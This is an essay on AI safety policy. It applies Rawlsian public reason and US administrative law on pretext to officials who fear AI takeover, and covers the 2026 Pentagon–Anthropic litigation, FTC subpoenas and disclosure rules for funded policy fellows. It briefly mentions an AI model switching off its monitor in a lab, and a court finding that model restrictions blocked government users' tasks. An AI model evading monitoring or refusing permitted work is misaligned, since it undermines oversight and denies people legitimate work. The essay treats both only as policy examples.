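These works are about religion, courts and the welfare state, so applying them to AI is an inference. It is a fairly simple one for the value of survival, since people of almost any faith or philosophy want their families and their country to survive. The preamble to the US Constitution, which Rawls used to illustrate political values, includes the phrase "the blessings of liberty to ourselves and our posterity". He also wrote that the idea of a date on which society would wind up its affairs is foreign to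 political society. A government that tries to prevent human extinction is therefore pursuing a purpose Rawls took for granted.

The factual claim that AI systems might escape human control is harder. People can assess it without a revelation, by reading the test results, following the arguments and looking for errors. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls wanted citizens to rely on widely accepted truths and on the conclusions of science when these aren't controversial. He excluded elaborate economic theories that are in dispute, and predictions of AI takeover are in dispute too.

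But a strict reading of this rule would exclude much of what legislators discuss. Experts also disagree about how much a chatbot would help a novice make a pathogen, or whether chip controls will slow China's army. Rawls himself discussed the "alleged" coming crisis in Social Security and called several proposals for dealing with it sensible. His rule could reasonably be applied by letting officials act on a disputed forecast if they present it as disputed and show their evidence. An official could accurately say that many AI researchers take the possibility of extinction seriously and that other experts find it baseless, but it would be misleading to say, "Science shows that AI will kill us."

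On this reading, extinction-level concern qualifies as a public reason, which weakens one excuse for leaving it out. A religious believer who keeps her theology out of a tax debate can say that she is respecting citizens who couldn't reasonably be expected to accept it. The adviser can't say this about AI takeover, which she leaves out because it is unpopular, or sounds like science fiction, or might annoy the president. Rawls's test concerns what people could reasonably accept, which may differ greatly from what they currently want to hear, so unpopular demands like the abolitionists' can still pass it.

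She may still have practical excuses, such as a short meeting or a committee that deals only with biosecurity. Public reason also doesn't require her to give every reason she has. If she believes the risk of bioweapons is enough to justify the law, she can give that reason alone and meet the standard.

Some people in AI safety have a further, much more contestable reason. Some longtermists hold that a future life counts as much as a present one, even if the person will exist only if humanity survives. Many thoughtful people disagree, and may think that we owe a great deal to people who will exist but nothing to people who merely could. Rawls would probably have treated the strong longtermist claim as part of a comprehensive doctrine, like a religion.

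Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a law reduces the chance of extinction by one in 1,000 but also delays medical advances, and a million people die as a result. With 8 billion people alive today, the lower risk saves 8 million lives on average, so the law is worth having even if we count only those people.

Now suppose the law reduces the chance of extinction by only one in 100,000. The benefit to the living falls to 80,000 lives, far below the million lost to the delay. But someone who also counts 10 trillion possible future people, and counts them equally, gets a benefit of about 100 million lives and will still want the law. Her case now depends on counting possible people equally, and many of the people who would die from the delay reject that doctrine.

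An official who supported the second law for the sake of those 10 trillion people would violate Rawls's proviso unless he could find another sufficient reason. An advocate could still raise the doctrine openly. Rawls thought that when two sides begin to doubt each other's loyalty to shared values, as in disputes about public money for church schools, it is wise for both to explain their deeper beliefs and how these support those values. Shyam Sankar of Palantir has accused effective altruists of putting future generations ahead of our own children. A longtermist could answer him in the same way, by explaining what she believes about the future and then showing why her bill makes sense for people already alive.

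### Officials and advocates

Rawls applied public reason to what he called the public political forum, which consists of judges, government officials (especially legislators and chief executives), and candidates for office with their campaign managers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also includes the staff of elected officials. Universities, churches and private associations belong to what Rawls called the background culture, where people may argue however they like. He also exempted the media. Even within the forum, he limited the duty to constitutional essentials and basic justice, though Quong and others extend it to ordinary laws. So a bill about software testing might fall under their version but not Rawls's.

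For AI policy, this implies that an agency head or a senator should meet a higher standard than a think-tank analyst or a PauseAI volunteer. Officials use power that belongs to all citizens, and people must obey a rule even if they find its reasoning poor. In the United States, courts can also review the reasons an agency gives. Advocates can only ask officials to act. They still shouldn't deceive anyone, but that is an ordinary moral duty and doesn't depend on public reason. A fellow in a senator's office is in between, since she works in government but someone outside it pays her.

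The same distinction applies to people who oppose AI regulation. A lobbyist for an AI company who says that a testing law would help China is sincere if he believes it and thinks it a sufficient reason to reject the law. To apply Audi's stricter test, we would ask whether he would still lobby if the law cost his employer nothing. Officials have less freedom in choosing which reasons to give. If Trump officials opposed limits on AI out of fear for the stock market, Rawls's standard would require them to believe that the other reasons they gave were sufficient. They would also have had little excuse for keeping quiet about the market, because protecting people's savings is an obvious public reason.

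Advocates can affect whether officials meet their own duty. Suppose the senator reads the adviser's case about bioweapons on the Senate floor and believes every word. He has given the public a sincere and sufficient reason for two clauses of her bill, but not for the limits on using AI to build its successors. The adviser knows a better reason for those limits but has never mentioned it to his office, so he won't be able to justify them if an AI company asks him to.

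## What does the law do when an agency hides its real reason?

A court may strike down a federal agency's regulation if the agency can't justify it, but it won't strike down a law containing the same measure just because the senator who proposed it can't justify it. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a 1946 law that governs how most US agencies make decisions, lets judges set aside agency actions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". Judges decide this mainly by examining the reasons the agency gave when it acted.

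### Judging the stated reason

*SEC v. Chenery* (1943) established that courts must judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave for it. The Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let a utility company's managers profit from shares they bought while the company was reorganising, saying that earlier court rulings required this. The Supreme Court read those rulings differently, and it wouldn't uphold the decision on a new argument from the commission's lawyers. The commission then made the same decision based on its own experience and the statute, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

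An agency can therefore often do what it wants if it gives a good reason, but it can't supply the reason later. This gives an official who is reluctant to mention AI takeover a practical reason to be candid. Suppose she writes a rule limiting how companies use AI to build its successors, and justifies it only by the risk of bioweapons. If a judge finds that argument too weak, government lawyers can't save the rule by explaining in court that it was meant to prevent loss of control.

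*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers v. State Farm* (1983) sets a test for whether an agency's stated reason is good enough. The Reagan administration had dropped a rule requiring new cars to have airbags or automatic seatbelts because it thought people would detach the belts. The Court found that officials should at least have considered requiring airbags. An agency fails the test if it relies on factors Congress didn't want it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, or gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. The bioweapons rule might well fail, even without proof that the official was insincere.

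Judges seldom ask what officials were really thinking. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court said lawyers should never have questioned the Secretary of Agriculture about how he decided what livestock agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge, because nobody may question a judge that way about a ruling. *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), a dispute over a highway through a Memphis park, left an exception for "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". The Court used that exception in 2019, as Ballotpedia's *Department of Commerce v. New York* explains.

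### The census question

In March 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were US citizens. He said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters from discrimination. Government experts expected the question to deter many immigrants from responding, leaving about 6.5 million people uncounted, according to WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*. The undercount could have cost Democrats seats in Congress.

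States, cities and campaign groups sued, and the case reached the Supreme Court as *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote the main opinion, agreed with the Court's other conservatives that Ross could legally ask about citizenship and had weighed the evidence reasonably. But Roberts joined the four liberals in ruling against him. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2019) summarised the ruling as finding that Ross's reason was reasonable and reasonably explained, but contrived.

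The Court reached that conclusion from the order of events. Ross had wanted the question since early 2017, soon after he took office, and he told his staff to arrange it. They looked for another agency that would request the data, and tried the Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department office that runs the immigration courts, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. Ross himself eventually spoke to the attorney general. In December 2017 the Justice Department sent a request that drew on material from Ross's staff. When the Census Bureau offered to discuss other ways of getting the data, the Justice Department declined to meet.

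Ross had presented all this as a response to a routine request. Roberts wrote that the evidence "does not match the explanation the Secretary gave", in a passage quoted in Steptoe's *Supreme Court Agrees with Judge Furman That Census Citizenship Question Was Added*. He also said judges were "not required to exhibit a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free". He accepted that much of what Ross did was normal, since agency heads often arrive with policies in mind, ask other agencies for support and get lawyers to find a legal basis. But taken together, the events suggested that the voting-rights reason, the only one Ross gave, had little to do with his decision.

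The Court sent the decision back to the Commerce Department without banning the question or saying what Ross's real reason was. The department could have tried again with a genuine reason, as SCOTUSblog noted at the time. But the government had said it needed to finish the forms within days, and President Trump gave up on the question in July.

Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action only because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He warned of a "Pandora's box" of similar challenges, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Sends 2020 Census Citizenship Question Back*. Justice Samuel Alito thought courts should not ask whether Ross's reasons were his "real reasons". They had a point, since opponents of almost any regulation can claim that officials had another motive. The ruling limits such claims by requiring strong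 evidence and allowing officials to have more than one reason.

### An official with two reasons

Roberts contrasted Ross's conduct with the typical case, in which an agency may have both stated and unstated reasons. A court may not reject the stated reason simply because the agency might also have had others, or because politics or the administration's priorities influenced the decision.

Suppose a Commerce Department official fears AI takeover more than anything else and writes a rule requiring companies to test whether their models could help someone make a pathogen. She has studied the evidence on pathogens and believes it justifies the test, so she cites it in the rule. Under the census ruling, her unstated fear of takeover wouldn't make the rule unlawful.

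Now suppose she has never found the bioweapons argument convincing. She decides on the rule because of the risk of AI takeover, asks two other agencies to request it, drafts the letter for the one that agrees, and then cites the letter as her only reason. This is very close to what Ross did.

The more common position is probably in between, where she believes the bioweapons argument but wrote the rule for another reason. The census ruling doesn't require the stated reason to be the main one, or one that would have moved her by itself. The law is therefore closer to Schwartzman's standard, which is about belief, than to Audi's, which is about motive.

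Courts apply something like Audi's test when they suspect a motive that the Constitution forbids. If an official punishes a company partly for criticising the government, the government has to show that it would have done the same thing without the criticism. But the Constitution doesn't forbid an official to act because she fears AI takeover, so she wouldn't normally face this test. A court could still set aside her decision under *State Farm* if the statute she used allowed her to act only for some other purpose.

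Proving a hidden motive is also difficult because judges usually see only the agency's official file. In the census case, the trial judge ordered officials to hand over more documents and answer questions. The Supreme Court thought that he had ordered this too early, but that documents the government later added to the file largely justified the order. An official who never mentions AI takeover in an email may leave nothing for a challenger to find, so the small number of successful pretext cases isn't evidence that pretext is rare.

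### Why security decisions get more room

In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), a year before the census ruling, the Supreme Court examined a president's motives much less closely. The case concerned a ban on entry to the United States from several countries, most of them mainly Muslim. Trump had called for a ban on Muslims during his campaign, and the challengers argued that the security reasons he gave in office were a cover for it. The Court upheld the entry ban by five votes to four. It assumed that it could look behind the official text, but asked only whether the policy was plausibly related to the stated aim.

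One justification for this deference is that the executive is better placed than a court to make the difficult predictions involved in judging security threats. But the case was about immigration and the Constitution, so it doesn't settle how courts should treat a technology rule under the APA. Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* proposes a compromise. Courts would defer when officials make an operational decision, such as which AI model to use on a military network. They would apply the census test when officials use a security power to punish someone and the evidence contradicts their explanation. The Supreme Court hasn't adopted this approach.

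For AI policy, the wording of particular statutes often matters more than either ruling:

| Action | Can a court use the APA to ask whether the reason was genuine? |
|---|---|
| An ordinary agency decision, such as the census question | Yes, if there is strong evidence of pretext |
| Export controls on AI chips | No, because the export-control statute excludes APA review |
| A final rule under the Defense Production Act | Yes, because the exemption covers only the procedure for making rules |
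| An executive order by the president | No, because the president isn't an agency under the APA |

The Commerce Department issues chip controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts export-control decisions from the APA's requirement to invite public comment and from its provisions on judicial review. Suppose a memo proved that officials had restricted chip sales only to delay AI takeover, and had made up the argument about China's army. A company that lost sales couldn't use the census ruling to overturn the controls, but it could still argue that they violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress had granted. The statute tells officials to use export controls for national security and foreign policy, but gives companies few ways to enforce this in court.

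The chip controls probably wouldn't need this protection, because their military reason appears genuine and any fear of AI takeover would only have been a second, unstated reason.

The reporting duty for large training runs was less protected from legal challenge. The Defense Production Act exempts regulations issued under it from the APA's rulemaking procedures, though it requires at least 30 days for public comment. It doesn't exempt them from judicial review under the APA. So if the Commerce Department had finalised the rule it proposed in September 2024, an AI company could have asked a court to set it aside as arbitrary or pretextual.

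The company would have struggled to show that anyone was hiding a fear of loss of control, because Biden's order had openly mentioned it. It could more plausibly have challenged the government's powers, arguing that a law about industry's capacity to support national defence doesn't authorise general checks on AI safety. No court had to decide, because Trump rescinded Biden's order before the Commerce Department issued a final rule.

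### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026, two courts reached opposite conclusions about why the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic. US defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of them. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

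On 27 February 2026, the day after Dario Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk. The formal decision followed on 3 March. Each side accused the other of hiding its aims. Hegseth wrote that Anthropic's "true objective" was a veto over military operations, while Anthropic argued that he was using national security as an excuse to punish it for its views.

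Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two statutes, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review decisions under one of them. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled on his use of the other statute in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). She applied the census ruling and found that the Pentagon's reasons "appear pretextual".

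As in the census case, much of Lin's evidence was about timing. Hegseth ordered the designation on a Friday. A memo setting out its factual basis was dated the following Monday, and he signed the designation the next day. The government cited *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which the Supreme Court accepted an agency's decision even though officials had favoured that outcome from the start. Lin replied that the agency in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering the policy.

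The Pentagon's explanation also changed. On 17 March Emil Michael, the official who wrote the memo, told the court that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. A week later he cited only the risk that Anthropic might tamper with future updates. Anthropic had given evidence that it couldn't reach its models once they were running on military systems, and the government didn't rebut that evidence.

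Lin found Michael's dealings with Anthropic hard to reconcile with his memo. Michael had called the company "hostile" and an unacceptable threat to national security, but on 4 March he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a new contract. A week before the designation, Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude, which would have meant treating the company as essential.

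Lin also ruled that the Pentagon had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public statements. The government had to show that it would have taken the same action, not just that it could have, if Anthropic had refused the contract terms quietly. Lin pointed out that officials had accepted the same restrictions for two years and raised no supply-chain concerns until the dispute became public.

In September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for considering Claude a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into its models had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. There had also been a dispute about whether the contract allowed the Pentagon to use Claude in a military operation overseas.

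Katsas drew a different conclusion from the same timeline. In a passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, but the Pentagon included it in a $200 million contract award in July 2025 and acted against it only after the company refused a contract term. He therefore saw "no causal connection" between the company's advocacy and the designation, and gave little weight to Hegseth's insults.

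The two statutes define the risk differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. The statute Lin considered covers sabotage by "an adversary", and she didn't think a stubborn supplier qualified. The statute before the D.C. Circuit covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, concluded that even this statute didn't authorise the designation, and she didn't decide whether Hegseth was punishing speech.

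Katsas's timeline is good evidence that the refused contract term led to the designation. It is weaker evidence that Hegseth feared sabotage, because a customer can be furious about a supplier's terms without expecting the supplier to tamper with the product. Michael's email suggests that he wasn't very afraid of sabotage, though negotiators sometimes keep talking to people they distrust, hoping a contract will solve the problem.

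Neither ruling is likely to be final. The government said it would appeal Lin's decision, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive.

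The dispute matters for officials who fear extinction as well as for those who dislike Anthropic. If courts accept security reasons with few questions, they will find it harder to catch officials who use security as cover, whether for punishing a critic or for slowing AI down.

### Safety incidents as consumer protection

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is examining AI safety under another accepted frame, consumer protection. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC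 is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

The FTC can act against business practices that are unfair or deceptive. Deception is easier to apply to AI safety. If a company tells customers that it keeps its models securely contained, and it doesn't, the FTC can object to the false promise without deciding how dangerous the models are. To show that a practice is unfair, the FTC has to prove that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh the injury.

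That covers some loss-of-control incidents better than others. An AI agent that breaks into a website and exposes its users' data may well injure consumers. A model that switches off its monitor inside a laboratory may be an important warning about takeover, but the FTC would have trouble calling it an unfair practice if nobody outside the company is affected. The FTC might still have a case if the company had told the public this couldn't happen.

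There is no evidence that the FTC is recasting a fear of extinction. Given the administration's quarrel with Anthropic, some people may suspect the opposite motive, a desire to punish a company that warns about AI. The subpoena to OpenAI and the demands to other companies count against that explanation but don't rule it out.

A company that suspects a hidden motive behind an agency's demand for information has limited options. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), courts generally enforce such a demand if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is reasonably specific and the information is relevant. The company can object that the agency is trying to harass it or punish its speech, but it needs evidence. The FTC would have to justify itself more fully if it went on to accuse the company of breaking the law.

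### People the rules don't cover

The APA applies to agencies, so it doesn't require legislators, think tanks or advocates to give genuine reasons. Courts uphold most economic laws if they can think of any rational basis for them, and the Supreme Court held in *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993) that it doesn't matter whether that basis motivated the legislature. If a senator voted for chip controls because he feared an AI takeover but talked only about China, the law would be just as valid. Laws that discriminate by race or religion get closer scrutiny, but a law requiring AI companies to test their models normally wouldn't.

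Advocates have even more freedom. An adviser who talks to a Commerce Department official only about bioweapons hasn't broken the APA, and her private fear of takeover doesn't make the resulting rule pretextual. The official may find her argument convincing and adopt it in good faith. A court would examine the official's reasons, so the adviser's unstated aim would matter only if there was evidence that the official shared it and was using her argument as cover.

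But the adviser can still weaken the rule by leaving out loss of control. When an agency invites public comments, it has to respond to the significant points people raise, and it can rely on their evidence in its final decision. The agency could use a comment explaining how an AI system might tamper with its successor to justify limits on AI systems doing that kind of development work. If the adviser mentions only pathogens and nobody else raises loss of control, the agency may adopt the limits without the only argument that could have persuaded a court to uphold them.

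## What should funded policy fellows and think tanks disclose?

A fellow may spend a year in a senator's office, reading bills and telling the senator which ones matter, while an outside adviser leaves after half an hour. Someone other than the senator pays the fellow's salary, sometimes with money from people who have strong views about AI.

### How a placement works

Congress takes fellows because it has few technical experts of its own. Travis Moore founded TechCongress, a nonprofit that places technologists in congressional offices, after running into this problem as a staffer. In 2013 his boss had to vote on a cybersecurity bill, and Moore needed someone to explain what it meant to anonymize data. He found nobody in Congress who could, so he asked a technology company's lobbyist. Moore (2021) estimated in *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress*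 that fewer than 20 of nearly 3,500 legislative staff had a background in technology.

The Horizon Institute's fellows work in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). A post on the forum LessWrong, *Want to work on US emerging tech policy*, advertised ten weeks of part-time training and one to two years of funding. For 2027, Opportunity Desk lists salaries of $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows. Horizon pays the fellows, and their host organizations direct their work. Some stay on after the fellowship. The Washington Examiner found that two fellows who had worked on export controls received offers to continue in government.

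Universities also lend people to government. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Rob Reich of Stanford recalls that Congress never funded the US AI Safety Institute, so the Commerce Department set it up with what he calls "couch change". He says one of his chief qualifications for working there was that he cost the government nothing, because Stanford had loaned him.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits cover the salaries of fellows on Capitol Hill and in federal agencies (Fortune, 2023). Ethics rules generally bar a fellow on loan to an agency from working on matters that would affect her own finances or those of the organisation that employs her. Under the House Ethics Manual, offices should not give fellows duties that would benefit their sponsor, except by broadening the fellow's knowledge. In the Senate, a fellow's supervisor has to report who is paying the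 fellow.

These rules are about benefits to the sponsor. Horizon makes no money from chip controls, so its fellows can work on them. The rules do much less to address a donor who gives to Horizon and also owns part of an AI company, and they don't address a fellow's own belief that AI might kill everyone.

### What outsiders can find out

In 2021 Congress had no public list of the fellowship programmes that supplied it with staff. Moore proposed a public register of every fellow paid by an outside body, listing the amount, the office, the original source of the money and any organisation it had passed through. He also wanted to bar fellows from lobbying their host office for a year after leaving, as Congress already does with some of its own staff. Moore runs a fellowship himself, so these rules would apply to his own programme.

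For now, the public depends largely on what each programme chooses to publish. TechCongress is fairly open about placements. Its *Where They're Serving* announces 15 fellows for 2026, and its *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* gives their host offices, backgrounds and interests. One fellow, on the majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, lists export controls, AI governance and competition with China. TechCongress' *Our team* says the organisation takes no corporate contributions and links to its policy on gifts. The same page thanks a law firm for free legal help and a software company for free access to its tools, which many people would count as a kind of corporate support.

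Horizon publishes profiles of its fellows and their placements. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, named the fellows in its own technology policy programme and said where they worked. Its description of Max Katz said that he handled technology and energy for Senator Martin Heinrich, helped with the Senate AI Caucus, and had previously worked at the chipmaker Nvidia, so readers could see his tie to industry as well as to the funder. RAND's reports normally say who paid for the research.

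A charity can leave its donors' names out of its public tax return, but the foundations that fund it must list their grants in theirs. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* counts $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024, based on such filings. The largest amount, $11.8 million, came from Dustin Moskovitz's Good Ventures. Another $14 million, or 47% of the total, came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both manage donor-advised funds, in which donors give money and later recommend which charities should receive it. The filings name these intermediaries but not the original donors, and they become public long after a fellow has started work.

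### How others handle it

AI companies also pay for fellows. In 2023 the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) placed six AI fellows in Senate offices with what it said was substantial support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. A senator might easily have assumed that the scientific community was funding these fellows. As with Horizon, the donors funded a respected nonprofit that placed the fellows, but these donors sell the products Congress was considering regulating.

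Congress requires more disclosure about who pays for a staffer's trip than about who pays a policy fellow's salary, which seems odd when the trip is a few nights in a hotel and the salary covers a year. Sludge's *AI lobbyists are flying congressional staffers around the country on luxury trips* (2026) used House and Senate disclosures to trace visits to San Francisco, Los Angeles and London, paid for by a little-known nonprofit with many AI industry lobbyists among its members. The sponsor of a trip must state, on a form that the Clerk of the House publishes, who is paying and whether anybody else gave money for it. A deliberate lie on the form can be a crime.

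Think tanks mostly decide for themselves what to reveal about private donors, and some publish full lists while others publish none. An analyst who testifies to a House committee has to disclose related federal grants and money from foreign governments, but generally not an ordinary private donation. Few think tanks report what their analysts believe, though readers can often guess from the institution's name.

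Journalism has a better model in the Tarbell Center, which pays reporters to cover AI in established newsrooms, with money from Open Philanthropy and other funders worried about AI. The centre publishes its donors' names and a range for each gift, such as $100,000 to $1 million. When a Tarbell fellow at NBC News wrote about OpenAI's legal tactics against critics, including the Future of Life Institute, NBC disclosed in the story that the institute helped fund the centre that paid the reporter. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, which is critical of the programme, reports both this disclosure and that the institute's latest tax filing didn't yet show the gift. NBC's readers therefore learned about the connection before they could have found it in tax records.

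### Money, ties and beliefs

Politico's 2023 reports on Horizon, and the replies to them, tended to treat a fellow's funding, connections and beliefs as one subject. They can come apart. Consider two invented fellows in the same Senate office:

| | Fellow from an AI safety background | Fellow from an industry background |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A nonprofit pays her, mostly with grants from a donor who fears extinction | A scientific society pays him, mostly with gifts from chipmakers |
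| Ties | She used to work at a research group with the same donor, and hopes to go back | He is on leave from a cloud computing company |
| Beliefs | She thinks AI could escape human control and kill everyone | He thinks slowing AI down would let China win |

If two donors swapped fellows, the fellows would still hold the same beliefs. A fellow might also take the money without sharing the donor's fears about AI, as some Horizon fellows evidently have.

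Funding ties between organisations are easy to overlook and can make advice look more independent than it is. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists grants from Horizon to other organisations, including $240,000 to TechCongress's foundation, $150,000 to the AAAS and $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists. These grants are not evidence that Horizon influences the recipients' fellows, but an office that checks a Horizon fellow's advice with a TechCongress fellow should know that Horizon has given money to TechCongress's foundation.

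Congress could avoid questions about outside funding by hiring its own experts. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until the 1990s, cost about $22 million a year when it closed. A modern equivalent might cost closer to $100 million. On a smaller scale, Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, describes a fellow who will join the Texas Republican's personal staff and work only on AI, apparently the first whom a House member has recruited directly. Moran will have no outside donor to look up, even if the fellow privately fears an AI takeover.

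### The case for disclosing beliefs

A belief can shape advice as much as a salary does. Suppose the senator has time for three of ten AI bills and asks the fellow from AI safety to choose them. She picks two on controlling advanced models and one on chatbots. Someone without her fear of extinction might have picked two on chatbots and one on jobs. Her memo can be accurate in every line and still reflect priorities she has never told the senator about.

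If the chief of staff knew about the fellow's fear, he could ask someone else to rank the same bills. Offices often make this kind of adjustment. A senator who hires a former prosecutor to work on sentencing expects her to see crime as prosecutors do, and asks a defence lawyer as well. But the chief of staff may not realise there is anything to adjust for. Horizon advertises a fellowship in emerging technology, and someone has to look elsewhere to learn that an effective altruism website lists the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under "Global catastrophic risks". Horizon may not use that label itself, but it suggests why some people apply.

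A policy fellow's funding is a poor guide to her views. A chief of staff who looked up Horizon's donors and assumed that its fellows feared extinction from AI would be right about some fellows and wrong about others. He might also ignore a fellow's advice on data privacy, even though her fear of extinction doesn't affect that advice.

### The case against

People ordinarily have a right to keep their convictions private, and government employers have a bad record when they ask about them. US civil service law bars agencies from discriminating by political affiliation, and the Privacy Act generally bars them from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights. A mandatory record of fellows' views on human extinction would be hard to reconcile with either law. A senator's personal office has more freedom to ask, because senators routinely choose staff who share their politics.

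In 2026, officials could also use a fellow's declaration as a loyalty test. President Trump has called the fear of AI takeover a hoax, and the Pentagon has contrasted "Americanism" with effective altruism. An agency fellow who declared that she feared takeover would give hostile officials a reason to remove her, however good her work was.

Labels would make this worse. In a 2024 survey that Forlini cites, 70% of effective altruists leaned left, and opponents have used some members' support for open borders to discredit the movement. A Republican office that read "effective altruist" on a form might infer views on immigration that the fellow has never held. The former Conjecture employee who discussed disclosure with Oliver Habryka in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* made a related complaint about journalists. The employee thought journalists could fairly treat a policy worker's ties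 to the movement as grounds for some suspicion, given the fraud at Sam Bankman-Fried's crypto exchange FTX, but said they usually left out that the same ties suggested long experience of thinking about catastrophic AI risk.

The demand is also selective. Nobody asks the fellow from industry to declare that he thinks regulation stifles innovation, although this belief could affect his ranking of the ten bills just as much. And fear of AI is no longer a fringe view. Forlini reports a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, so most Americans would have to declare this fear if a form asked about it.

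These objections are strong against a public register of beliefs but weaker against a fellow telling her own supervisor which dangers she takes most seriously. This disclosure needs no label, and the supervisor can ask every fellow the same question, regardless of who funds them.

### Habryka's warning

Habryka, who runs LessWrong, worried in 2023 that secrecy would provoke a purge. He imagined people in the US and British governments suddenly noticing that an intense social group with a shared ideology had gained a lot of power. Because they wouldn't know who belonged to it or how to find out, they would conclude that "paranoia is really the only option". He called this a "McCarthy-esque immune reaction", after the senator who hunted for communists in the 1950s.

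He didn't think people always had to reveal their associations. He would help friends hide from an authoritarian regime, and he thought gay people had been entitled to conceal their sexuality from a society that treated them unreasonably. But he thought effective altruists would need serious grounds to expect that people who learned of the connection would do something quite unreasonable. It wasn't enough to have considered the public's concerns and decided they were mistaken.

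The collapse of FTX changed Habryka's mind about how much privacy the effective altruism movement could claim. Bankman-Fried had been lobbying for crypto regulation that Habryka believed would have given FTX something close to a monopoly. Habryka saw some differences between Bankman-Fried's methods and those of other effective altruists in Washington, but said he couldn't really tell them apart. So the public had good reason to want to know who was connected to whom.

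Habryka was pleased that Politico had written about the network, and considered publishing his own account, naming people and organisations. He held back partly because he had promised to keep too many secrets and partly because he expected to make enemies. The former employee also feared making enemies, and worried about harming good plans. A junior fellow was unlikely to be the first to disclose such details if someone as blunt as Habryka found it this hard.

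Three years later, officials did turn on effective altruism by name, which partly supports his prediction. But they did so just after Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and announced his fears on television, so the immediate cause wasn't the discovery of a secret. Openness about the danger evidently doesn't protect people from attack, though it does remove one line of attack. Shyam Sankar of Palantir could hardly have called the movement an "unseen force" if its members had routinely told their employers about it.

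Using the warning to argue for compulsory disclosure is ironic, because investigators in McCarthy's time demanded that witnesses declare their affiliations and name their friends. A government list of people who fear AI takeover would contain the kind of information those investigators wanted.

### Four rules, tried on one fellow

Take the fellow from AI safety again, and suppose her office wants a rule for her and for everyone after her.

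A public list of funders is the easiest disclosure to defend. It would show that the nonprofit pays her, that most of its money came from one donor, and whether that donor has invested in AI companies. It would leave her beliefs private, and the same rule would apply to the fellow whom chipmakers support. The list would need to trace money back to its original source, as Moore proposes. Otherwise, naming "National Philanthropic Trust" would satisfy the requirement without identifying the original donor. The chief of staff would still have to guess what she believes, and might be wrong.

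Recusal works for narrow conflicts. She should stay out of any decision about a grant to her old research group, and he should stay out of a tax break for his cloud company. A broader rule would be impractical. Tim Stretton, of the Project on Government Oversight, thinks fellows shouldn't work on policies in which their funder has an interest, but her funder has an interest in nearly all AI policy. She would have little AI policy to work on, and the office would go back to calling lobbyists, as Moore did in 2013. Recusal makes even less sense for beliefs, because any expert on AI will have views about which of its dangers matter.

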